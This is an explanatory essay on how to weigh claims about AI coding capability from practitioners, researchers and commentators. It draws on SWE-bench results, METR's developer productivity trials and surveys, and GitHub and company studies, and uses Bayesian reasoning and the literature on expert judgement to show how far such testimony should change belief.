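# Weighing Claims about AI Capability from Practitioners, Researchers and Commentators

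## What a capability claim says and when it is evidence

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, how useful it is, or what it will do or cause by some date. Most such claims come from three groups. Practitioners use AI systems for paid or production work and base their claims on that use. Researchers build, test or study the systems, inside or outside companies. Commentators interpret AI for the public and rely mostly on evidence that other people gathered. Their claims often conflict, and readers who can't rerun the experiments or watch the work have to decide how much each claim should change their credence, the probability they give to a statement being true.

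Claims about AI capability conflict partly because people use the same words for different things. "AI can now write software" may refer to a test score, success at a task under stated conditions, usefulness at work, an effect on the world, or a forecast. Coding is a good field for telling these apart because researchers have taken measurements at several points between the test and the finished product.

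### Five kinds of claim

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. It consists of 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source software projects. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the model receives the code as it stood before the fix and a description of the issue, then writes a patch. A program then runs one set of tests that should pass only if the patch solves the problem, and another set that should pass only if the rest of the code still works. A score of 60% means only that the patches for 60% of the issues passed these tests.

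The claim that a project's maintainers (the developers who decide what enters its code) would accept the patch is a separate one, about success at a task. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a test of this by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told where the patches came from. Because reviewers are also inconsistent about human work, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a raw 34% counts as 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

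Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects better prompting to remove many of the faults. The newest model in the sample dates from September 2025, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current systems.

A claim about usefulness at work, such as that AI saves developers time, can be false even when the AI writes patches that a maintainer would accept, because explaining the problem and checking the result can take as long as writing the fix. METR notes that in its early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues unaided. Most other studies found more favourable results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Demirer, Musolff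 and Yang (2026), gives the usual range of estimates as gains of 15–50%, mostly with earlier tools.

Their own study also measures effects on the world. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. They used the earlier period because too many apparent non-users in the same period may be using AI in private. After developers had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone, they wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits, which are recorded bundles of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the versions packaged for users, rose by 30%. The supply of new apps grew unevenly across four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps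 in their first three months did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another; at zero, a firm needs both in fixed proportion. A low value implies a ceiling. Let X be the code that reaches a stage and H the human effort there, with equal weights (an illustrative choice). The standard production function with this elasticity is then

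Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If H stays at 1, output is 1 when X is 1, about 1.21 when X doubles, and never more than 1.26, however much code there is. So the claims "AI multiplies the code a developer writes" and "AI barely changes how much software people get" can both be true.

The study is limited because developers chose when to adopt a tool, and some may have done so just as a busy period began. Placebo tests with non-AI tools and matching on earlier activity reduce this concern but don't eliminate it. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, and show quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

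Even if the 30% rise in releases is exactly right, a forecast that releases will double by 2028 depends on things nobody has measured, such as whether later tools take over the reviewing as well as the writing. Extending a trend line is not much more reliable. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores did. When it kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be widening or closing.

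The same caution applies to sceptics. A system that fails on one unaided attempt may still be useful to someone who can correct it and try again. A sceptic who concludes from rejected patches that a tool is useless skips the same steps as a vendor who concludes from a high score that the tool will transform an industry.

### What each claimant can see, and what each has to gain

Practitioners see the work itself, including parts that no benchmark contains, such as an old codebase with undocumented habits. When they report that a tool fixed a particular fault on a particular day, there is usually little reason to doubt them. But they don't see how the same work would have gone without the tool, so their estimates of time saved deserve much less trust than their descriptions of what happened. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* recounts that developers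 in METR's 2025 trial took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Interests can also bias practitioners for or against the tools, since a consultant who sells AI-assisted work gains from praising them and a specialist whose reputation depends on doing the work by hand gains from their faults.

Researchers can hold the tasks fixed and vary one thing at a time, and those inside a company may also see unreleased systems and records of use. But they work at a distance from ordinary conditions. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) traces much overstatement to developers who test systems in tidy laboratory settings and then release them into messier ones. A tool that reads scans well at one hospital may fail at the next. Funders who expect quick returns also reward researchers for exaggerating speed and novelty. Thais cites the Chinese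 company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition benchmark to get figures for its marketing.

Critics can overreach too. In the same paper, Thais judged that the faults of large language models left them "perhaps of limited practical utility". What Demirer and colleagues later measured among programmers is in tension with that judgment, although "limited" is so vague that almost any finding would be consistent with it.

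Company announcements need particular care because they mix the kinds of claim. *A natural language interface for everyday life* (Zhang, Blodgett and Markl, 2026) studied the marketing and technical pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's page for its model GPT-5 placed scores on a school mathematics competition near a benchmark the company had made itself and a list of uses that ran from poetry to understanding cancer risk. A reader can infer from such a page that the scores prove the uses, even if the page never says so. The study examines the social function of these texts and deliberately leaves aside whether the claims are true, so it gives a reason to check each item on the page separately but no evidence that any of them is false.

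Commentators can compare more sources than a practitioner would have time to read, but they seldom have the means to check them. Newport's *No One Knows Anything About AI* contrasts two stories about coding. In one, Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, says AI tools cut his engineers' tasks from "three or four days to one hour", and a headline attributes 64,000 technology job losses to AI. In the other, METR's trial finds a slowdown, and experienced engineers dismiss the idea that their profession will disappear. Newport, himself a computer scientist, concludes that nobody yet knows anything for sure about AI's impacts.

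That conclusion is stronger than the material requires. Srinivas spoke about usefulness in one firm, METR measured usefulness for different developers on different tasks, and the headline asserted an effect on the world, so each could be right or wrong independently of the others. Newport is more helpful on the job losses. He traces the Microsoft story back to the company's announcement, in which the cuts fell across divisions such as gaming and served to free money for AI investment. Both alarm and debunking attract readers, but a commentator adds information by going back to the original in this way, not by only repeating a striking figure.

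One person can hold several of these roles. Srinivas runs an AI company, employs practitioners, and passes on what he takes their experience to be. An engineer at an AI laboratory may both build a model and use it for her own work. It is therefore better to assign the role to each claim than to the person, and to look at what observations the speaker based it on.

### How far testimony should move credence

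Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its simplest form,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a speaker would have said the same thing whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and the statement should not change the reader's estimate of whether the claim is true, even if the speaker is sincere.

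Here is an example with invented numbers. A reader gives 30% to the claim that a coding tool doubles a team's output, and then hears the seller praise it. Sellers praise tools that double output with probability 0.9 and tools that do not with probability 0.7, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. The reader's credence rises from 30% to about 36%. An independent laboratory then runs a test that a tool passes with probability 0.8 if it doubles output and 0.1 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 8. A pass alone would raise the original 30% to about 77%. After the seller's praise, it raises 36% to about 82%.

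The seller's praise is weak evidence because the seller would probably praise the tool whether or not it doubles output. For the same reason, a seller's decision not to praise it is informative. With these numbers, the seller declines with probability 0.1 if the tool doubles output and 0.3 if it does not, so declining lowers credence that the tool doubles output from 30% to about 13%. Admissions against a speaker's interest therefore deserve attention.

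The ratio of 8 also depends on who chose the test. Suppose the seller runs ten independent tests of the same kind and publishes one pass. A tool that doubles output would almost certainly pass at least one of the ten, but a tool that doesn't would still pass at least one about 65% of the time. The ratio drops to roughly 1.5, so the published pass raises the probability that the tool doubles output from 30% to about 40%, instead of to 77%. Such a selection effect (a distortion that arises because the results people see are not typical of all the results) can remove most of an accurate report's value as evidence.

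Repetition raises a related difficulty. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows with the same rule why two reports that share a source do not count twice. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the product of two fractions:

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not-H).

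If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and Y adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether H is true. In the example above, a reader who treated the seller's praise and five press reports repeating it as six independent pieces of evidence would raise their confidence from 30% to 66%, when the evidence supports only 36%. Newport and Dubach both report METR's 19% slowdown, so someone who has read both knows about only one trial.

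Y's agreement with X adds weight if Y could have noticed that X was wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief separately, for instance through another experiment, or Y may have examined X's reasons, looked for objections X had missed, and found that those objections failed.

### Choosing between experts

Outside a worked example, a reader has to estimate the likelihoods, often for two experts who disagree about something the reader does not understand. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson may have in this position: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

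Experts' arguments are hard to judge directly, since a layperson cannot check many of the premises, but Goldman allows them to be used indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows the subject better, although quick and polished replies may only show practice at debating. Agreement counts to the extent that the experts are reliable and reached their views at least partly independently, so the larger camp is not always the better guide. Credentials ultimately depend on agreement among the people who award them. They have a further drawback for claims about AI, because a doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone knows how models work but is little evidence that they can predict whether hospitals will change their staffing.

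Goldman's evidence on interests is a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so the difference is not an exact measure of bias, but a reader should still give a favourable result less weight when a drug company sponsored the study.

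Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can sometimes check a statement later that they could not judge when it was made, so someone who cannot judge an expert's present answers may still be able to judge past ones. For example, few people can calculate the date of a distant solar eclipse, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens on the predicted day. An expert who is repeatedly right about such matters, particularly where many answers were possible, must have some knowledge that others lack. Predictions about AI can work in the same way if they are clear enough for an outsider to check.

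All five still require judgement. A reader needs some knowledge of the field to see that two apparently separate experts trained in the same group, or that a record of success concerns an easier question than the current one.

### When experience deserves trust

Practitioners often offer only a feel for what the tools can do, without an argument. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out when to trust such intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must have stable links between the cues a person can notice and what happens next, and the person must have had a proper chance to learn those links through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

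Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test detected it. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, because the events they predict are nearly unpredictable from what they can observe. Confidence doesn't help distinguish these cases, since it tends to reflect how consistent a person's information is, not how good it is. Kahneman and Klein also stress that expertise is usually "fractionated". Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud poorly, without noticing where their skill ends.

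Work with AI systems partly meets these conditions. A programmer who asks for a small function learns within a minute whether it runs, and does this many times a day. Over some months, that could well produce a sound sense of which requests a given model will handle. But the environment keeps changing. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review of professions, which found that experts do better with static material than with changing material, and Demirer and colleagues count three generations of coding tool between 2022 and 2026. New models can differ in how they fail as well as in how often they succeed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, both from Anthropic, METR saw little rise in accepted patches, but many that would earlier have failed the automated tests now failed only on code quality. A user who had learned to look for code that breaks would have been looking for the wrong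 fault. Some habits surely carry over from one model to the next, but it is hard to predict which.

Feedback is also uneven. A developer finds out quickly whether code runs, must wait to find out whether colleagues can maintain it two years later, and never finds out how long the job would have taken without AI. So an experienced developer may be an excellent judge of whether a patch is right, a poor judge of how much AI speeds her up, and no better than an attentive newspaper reader at predicting the future of her profession. Researchers who build the models also get limited feedback. They can check their expectations against each release, but releases are few compared with the thousands of cases from which a nurse or a chess player learns.

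### The five elements of a concrete claim

All of these methods need claims that can turn out wrong. The claim that AI will transform programming fits a 5%, 30% or 500% rise in releases. The evidence is about equally probable whether the speaker is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. Nobody learns anything from the outcome, and the speaker doesn't build a track record.

A concrete claim specifies the system, the task, the conditions, the measure of success and the date precisely enough for opponents to agree afterwards whether it came true. The statement that Newport quotes from Srinivas is more specific than most, but it leaves gaps in nearly all of these details.

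| Element | Srinivas's claim | A concrete version (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot | One tool, with its version, the model inside it and the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions) |
| Task | Engineers' tasks, of no stated kind | Bug reports on the company's main product |
| Conditions | Perplexity's engineers; nothing further | A coin toss decides whether an engineer handles a report with the tool or without it |
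| Measure of success | Time per task, from three or four days to one hour | Median working hours until a reviewer accepts the fix, at least halved |
| Date | None | Reports filed in March 2027, with the count on 30 June |

Each detail that a claim leaves out gives its defender a way to dismiss contrary evidence. If a critic finds no speed-up, the defender can reply that the critic used last year's model, chose unsuitable tasks, or should wait. An unspecified measure of success probably leaves the most room for this, because honest people can report very different numbers for the same events. Demirer and colleagues could have reported a 180% rise by counting commits or a 30% rise by counting releases, with the same developers and tools.

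The precise claim in the right-hand column covers only one team and one month, which is too narrow for a reader who wants to know about the software industry. A speaker with a broad thesis can make several concrete claims, some further removed from the test than others, such as one about accepted patches, one about releases and one about what customers use. The speaker can also give each claim a probability, which others can score once the dates have passed.

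## Software developers who estimated their own speed-up

METR's early 2025 trial closely resembled the illustrative test in the table above: for each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether a developer could use AI. METR also asked the developers how much they thought AI had helped, so readers can compare their beliefs with the times they recorded. The developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The trial and the studies that followed it support a narrower conclusion than that practitioners' reports about AI are worthless.

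### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for the task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. The developers usually recorded their screens, and they noted the time each task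 took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

The order of these steps matters. Because the developers fixed the tasks before the toss, AI couldn't make them look more productive by splitting one job into three or by padding the code. The toss also supplies the counterfactual (what would have happened without AI) that an individual never sees. Over many tasks, the two groups differ on average only in whether AI was allowed, so the difference between their times is an estimate of its effect. Becker and colleagues defined that effect as

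S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI not allowed) − 1,

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average. Based on the raw averages, S was +34%. Judging by the developers' own predictions, however, the tasks with AI allowed were by chance slightly harder. A regression that adjusts for this lowered the estimate to +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The table applies each group's estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

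| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 62 |
| The developers, forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| The developers, estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The interval only just excludes zero, so the trial is modest evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence that they overestimated the help they got. Even at the favourable end of the interval, 102 minutes, their estimate of 80 was 22 minutes too low.

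The developers, economists and machine-learning experts all erred in the same direction. The developers' forecasts were the closest, even though the economists and machine-learning experts had detailed information about the study and the projects, as well as a small payment for accuracy. The developers misjudged the difference AI made, but they could usually tell a long job from a short one. The correlation between their predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it (1 would be a perfect linear relation).

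### Why AI may have slowed them down

A slowdown from an optional tool is odd, because a developer who knew when AI would waste her time could leave it alone on those tasks and lose nothing. Becker and colleagues found support for five explanations of the slowdown. One is the developers' optimism, since people who expect a tool to help will keep using it where it doesn't.

The other four factors concern the setting and the tools. The slowdown was larger on tasks that the developers knew well, where a tool had less to add. The projects were large and on average ten years old, and the developers said that AI performed badly on such code. They also said it lacked unwritten knowledge about how the project worked. They accepted less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to clean up its code.

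Researchers used screen recordings to label what the developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of usable video from 74 tasks. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. Some told METR that the work took less effort. If people judge speed partly by effort, that could explain why they felt faster, though Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease among ten factors on which their evidence was unclear.

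The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating, an unfamiliar editor and the use of outdated models. They warn against relying on any single item in this list, because 246 tasks are too few to compare many subgroups reliably.

The sample also limits the result, because sixteen veterans of mature projects are not typical programmers. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found gains among other developers by combining three earlier experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, which gave a random subset of 4,867 developers access to AI code completion. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%). Less experienced developers gained more. The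 two results aren't strictly comparable, because a count of completed tasks is easier to inflate than the time taken on a task fixed in advance, but both are consistent with AI helping least where developers already knew the code best.

### Why the follow-up broke down

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes what went wrong. Ten of the original developers returned, 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

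METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. By then many developers disliked the idea of doing half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by declining. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

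An invented example shows how this hides a gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four.

1. If she submits all ten, AI saves 270 of 1,000 minutes, and a large enough experiment will find a saving of 27%.
2. If she withholds two of the four tasks on which AI helps most, it saves 150 of the remaining 800 minutes, or about 19%.
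3. If she withholds all four, the experiment finds 5%.

The coin toss makes the comparison fair among the tasks submitted, but it cannot correct for tasks that never entered the study. Missing developers cause the same problem, because if those who gain most from AI stay away, the average gain among the rest is lower than the average for everyone.

Developers can also abandon tasks after random assignment. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. Suppose four tasks would take 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours by hand, an average of 3, and AI cuts the average to 2. If the developer abandons the six-hour task when she has to do it by hand, the tasks she finishes by hand also average 2 hours, and AI seems to save no time.

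All this makes an underestimate likely but doesn't prove one. Developers withheld the tasks on which they *expected* AI to help most, and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations could be. The key question is whether they at least knew which tasks AI helped with more. The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) examined this using METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. Over the whole sample, AI cut times by about 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that their expectations were somewhat informative, although TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a bigger contrast, and reports no margins of error.

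TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, including a developer with an estimated 25% gain. This gave a saving of about 20%. TFD calls this a rough exploration that deliberately leans towards large gains. But nobody observed the missing tasks, and if most were the kind that AI cuts from twenty hours to two, the true figure could be much higher.

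It was less clear how other problems affected the results. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and then couldn't say how long the first had taken. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

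Some posts claimed that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost, and the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns readers about them. The 18% comes from the ten returning developers alone, and its interval includes a slowdown. 18% is also the wrong number for a productivity boost, since someone who needs 18% less time per task completes about 22% more tasks per hour.

### Speed and value

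If people won't work without AI, the simplest alternative is to ask them what difference it makes. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers for *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026). They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. Their median estimate was that AI made their tasks three times as fast. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median estimates for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

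Both answers can be correct, because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken her much longer, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project, so she might never have built it without AI.

In an invented example, a researcher works 40 hours a week. An analysis is worth 10 units to her project and takes 8 hours by hand or 6 with AI. A dashboard is worth 4 units and takes 20 hours by hand or 2 with AI, and the project can use five of them. Without AI she does only analyses, because they yield 1.25 units an hour and dashboards yield 0.2. With AI, dashboards yield 2 units an hour and analyses 1.67, so she builds all five dashboards and spends the remaining 30 hours on analyses.

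| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses completed | 5 | 5 |
| Dashboards completed | 0 | 5 |
| Hours worked | 40 | 40 |
| Hours the same work would take by hand | 40 | 140 |
| Value of the work | 50 | 70 |

Suppose a worker used to spend a 40-hour week on five analyses, which now take her 30 hours with AI, a speed-up of 1.33 times. Her mix of tasks has since changed, and the work she did in 40 hours this week would have taken 140 without AI, so she can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.5 times. The value of her week has risen by a factor of 1.4. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) draws the same distinction between gains on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. An employer who wants to know how much more the team will achieve should care mainly about value, but METR suspects that people asked about productivity tend to think of speed.

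Speed-ups can be very large on the tasks that people now choose to do with AI. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time people had actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. This method doesn't rely on the staff's own impressions, but it does rely on a language model's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. It also counts the full time needed to build something like a dashboard by hand, even if people might not have built it without AI.

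In the survey, METR's employees reported the lowest gains in value of any group METR examined. They knew about the 2025 trial and may have corrected for the error it revealed, which is the explanation METR weakly favours. Alternatively, they may have corrected too far, had different work, or had fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps.

METR also took a closer look at seven respondents who had claimed a gain in value of 10 times or more on at least two of the questions. For two of them it could inspect published work, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. In two more cases the descriptions didn't match what METR believed agents could do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity more than in value. The other two had given too little detail to judge. So the check confirmed none of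 the seven claims, but it also refuted only two with any confidence, and the respondents who made more ordinary claims received no such check. (Some reports elsewhere go higher still, such as the estimates of up to twelvefold by Anthropic staff that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes.)

The sample was not representative. METR found many participants through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer, particularly as the survey was long, although METR paid most of those who took part. The answers were at least moderately consistent with each other. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and METR had no measurement of the same people's output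 to compare with them. Respondents also estimated that a year earlier, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The survey and the trial covered different people and different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about the upward trend in respondents' answers.

### One task and two models

In November 2026, METR tried another way around the refusals. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant tried to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus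 4.6 reached after eight, so METR reports a speed-up of 1.8 times (8 divided by 4.4).

This design removes two of the main faults of the follow-up. METR chooses the task, so participants can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, and nobody has to work without AI. But the result compares one AI model with another, so calculating the gain over unaided work also requires knowing how much Opus 4.6 sped people up. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast as working by hand on this script, Fable 5 made them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made them three times as fast, the figure for Fable 5 is 5.4.

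A program's running time is also an unusually convenient goal, since a person and an AI can both measure it within minutes and try again. Much research has no such measure. METR presents the experiment as a pilot, in a series of notes that get less review than its full research posts. The 1.8 is therefore better read as a first estimate for one task than as a general rate of progress between the two models.

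### Pull requests, releases and downloads

Company records avoid self-reports and cover ordinary work, but they bring back the problem that developers choose whether to use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging) merged per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

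To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with her own past output, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If a developer went from 10 pull requests a month to 15 after adopting AI, while those colleagues went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25. In the real data, output rose by about 12% when a developer started to use AI and kept growing as she used it more. With strict controls for company-wide changes each month, the gain reached a factor of about 1.5. It reached a factor of 2 only after roughly nine months of use.

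Those months may help explain the difference from METR's trial, where fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with it, but improvement may take longer to appear. The tools had also improved by 2026. He and colleagues found most of the gain in newer code and almost none in the company's old code, which is most like the mature projects in METR's trial, so the two studies agree well on this point.

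When managers make the number of pull requests a target, engineers can raise it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues checked whether this explained the doubling and found that the additional pull requests were in fact larger and more often contained features or bug fixes. Longer working time accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment while automated tools took over much of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, but some damage from hasty review, such as code that nobody fully understands, may take years to appear.

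He and colleagues consider the gain well supported but its exact size uncertain, because the developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it. The company placed no limits on spending for AI tools and encouraged everyone to experiment, so the researchers treat the result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

Pull requests are an intermediate step toward software that people use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that all tools together raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. They found that the gains also shrank between coding and release within each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

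Downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the new releases in app stores, as MIT Sloan points out in its account of the same research, and Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or users may take time to find the good ones, and the researchers can't tell from their data which explanation is right. If it is the second, today's figures understate what the tools will eventually contribute.

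These studies don't measure the same thing as METR's trial, so their numbers can't confirm or refute the developers' estimates of time saved. For example, a developer may finish each task in half the time and spend the rest of the day on reviews. The studies do show that a team can learn a good deal about AI's effects from records it already keeps, without asking anyone how much faster they feel.

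### What developers can notice

The case for ignoring practitioners altogether rests mainly on the 2025 trial, in which developers reported a speed-up even though measurements showed they had slowed down. If developers report a speed-up almost regardless of what happened, the likelihood ratio of such a report is close to 1, like that of the seller's praise.

But the 2025 trial alone isn't enough to estimate that ratio. It shows how one group of developers answered when AI had slowed them down on average. Estimating the ratio also requires knowing how such people answer when AI has helped them, and how much their answers rise with the size of the help. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and experimental measurements of the same effect from the same people. Subtracting the trial's gap of about 40 percentage points from every later claim would therefore be a mistake.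 A developer who says in late 2026 that AI halves her time may be exaggerating by more than that, by less, or not at all.

Estimates of time saved are only a small part of what practitioners report. Their descriptions of what a tool did, for instance that it misread an old part of the code, are more trustworthy than their estimates, and other people can often check them. METR relied on such descriptions when it tried to explain the slowdown it had measured. The same developers who misjudged AI's overall effect told METR that AI could add little to what they already knew from experience, which fits the finding that the slowdown was worse on familiar tasks.

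Judgements about whether an output is good enough belong here too, because they require a standard but no counterfactual. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This result is weak evidence about whether the models save staff time, since a draft that falls short can still be a useful start.

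Reports that a task has become possible can be partly checked. When a biologist who has never programmed says she has built a tool that sorts her images, anyone can check whether the tool exists and works. Her claim that she couldn't have built it before is counterfactual, but it is easy to judge if she had wanted such a tool for years and never managed to make it. The claim becomes harder to judge when she turns it into a multiple. A programmer might have needed 200 hours, and she needed 5, so she could call it a fortyfold speed-up. But she would never have spent 200 hours on it, and the figure doesn't measure what the tool is worth to her research.

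The refusals in METR's follow-up are also evidence, since developers gave up paid work, or kept their most tedious tasks out of the study, to keep using AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a hypothetical version of the same choice. When asked what they would trade to keep advanced coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These choices are good evidence that people value the tools but weaker evidence that the tools speed up their work, because people will also make sacrifices for work that is less tiring, and OpenAI's staff have an interest in the success of its products.

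METR advises companies that want better estimates from practitioners to define exactly what they are asking about, preferably value rather than speed. It also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased about a team's output than each member is about her own. A developer can run a similar trial on her own work by listing the week's tasks, tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one, and recording the hours, provided she includes the tasks she dreads doing by hand.

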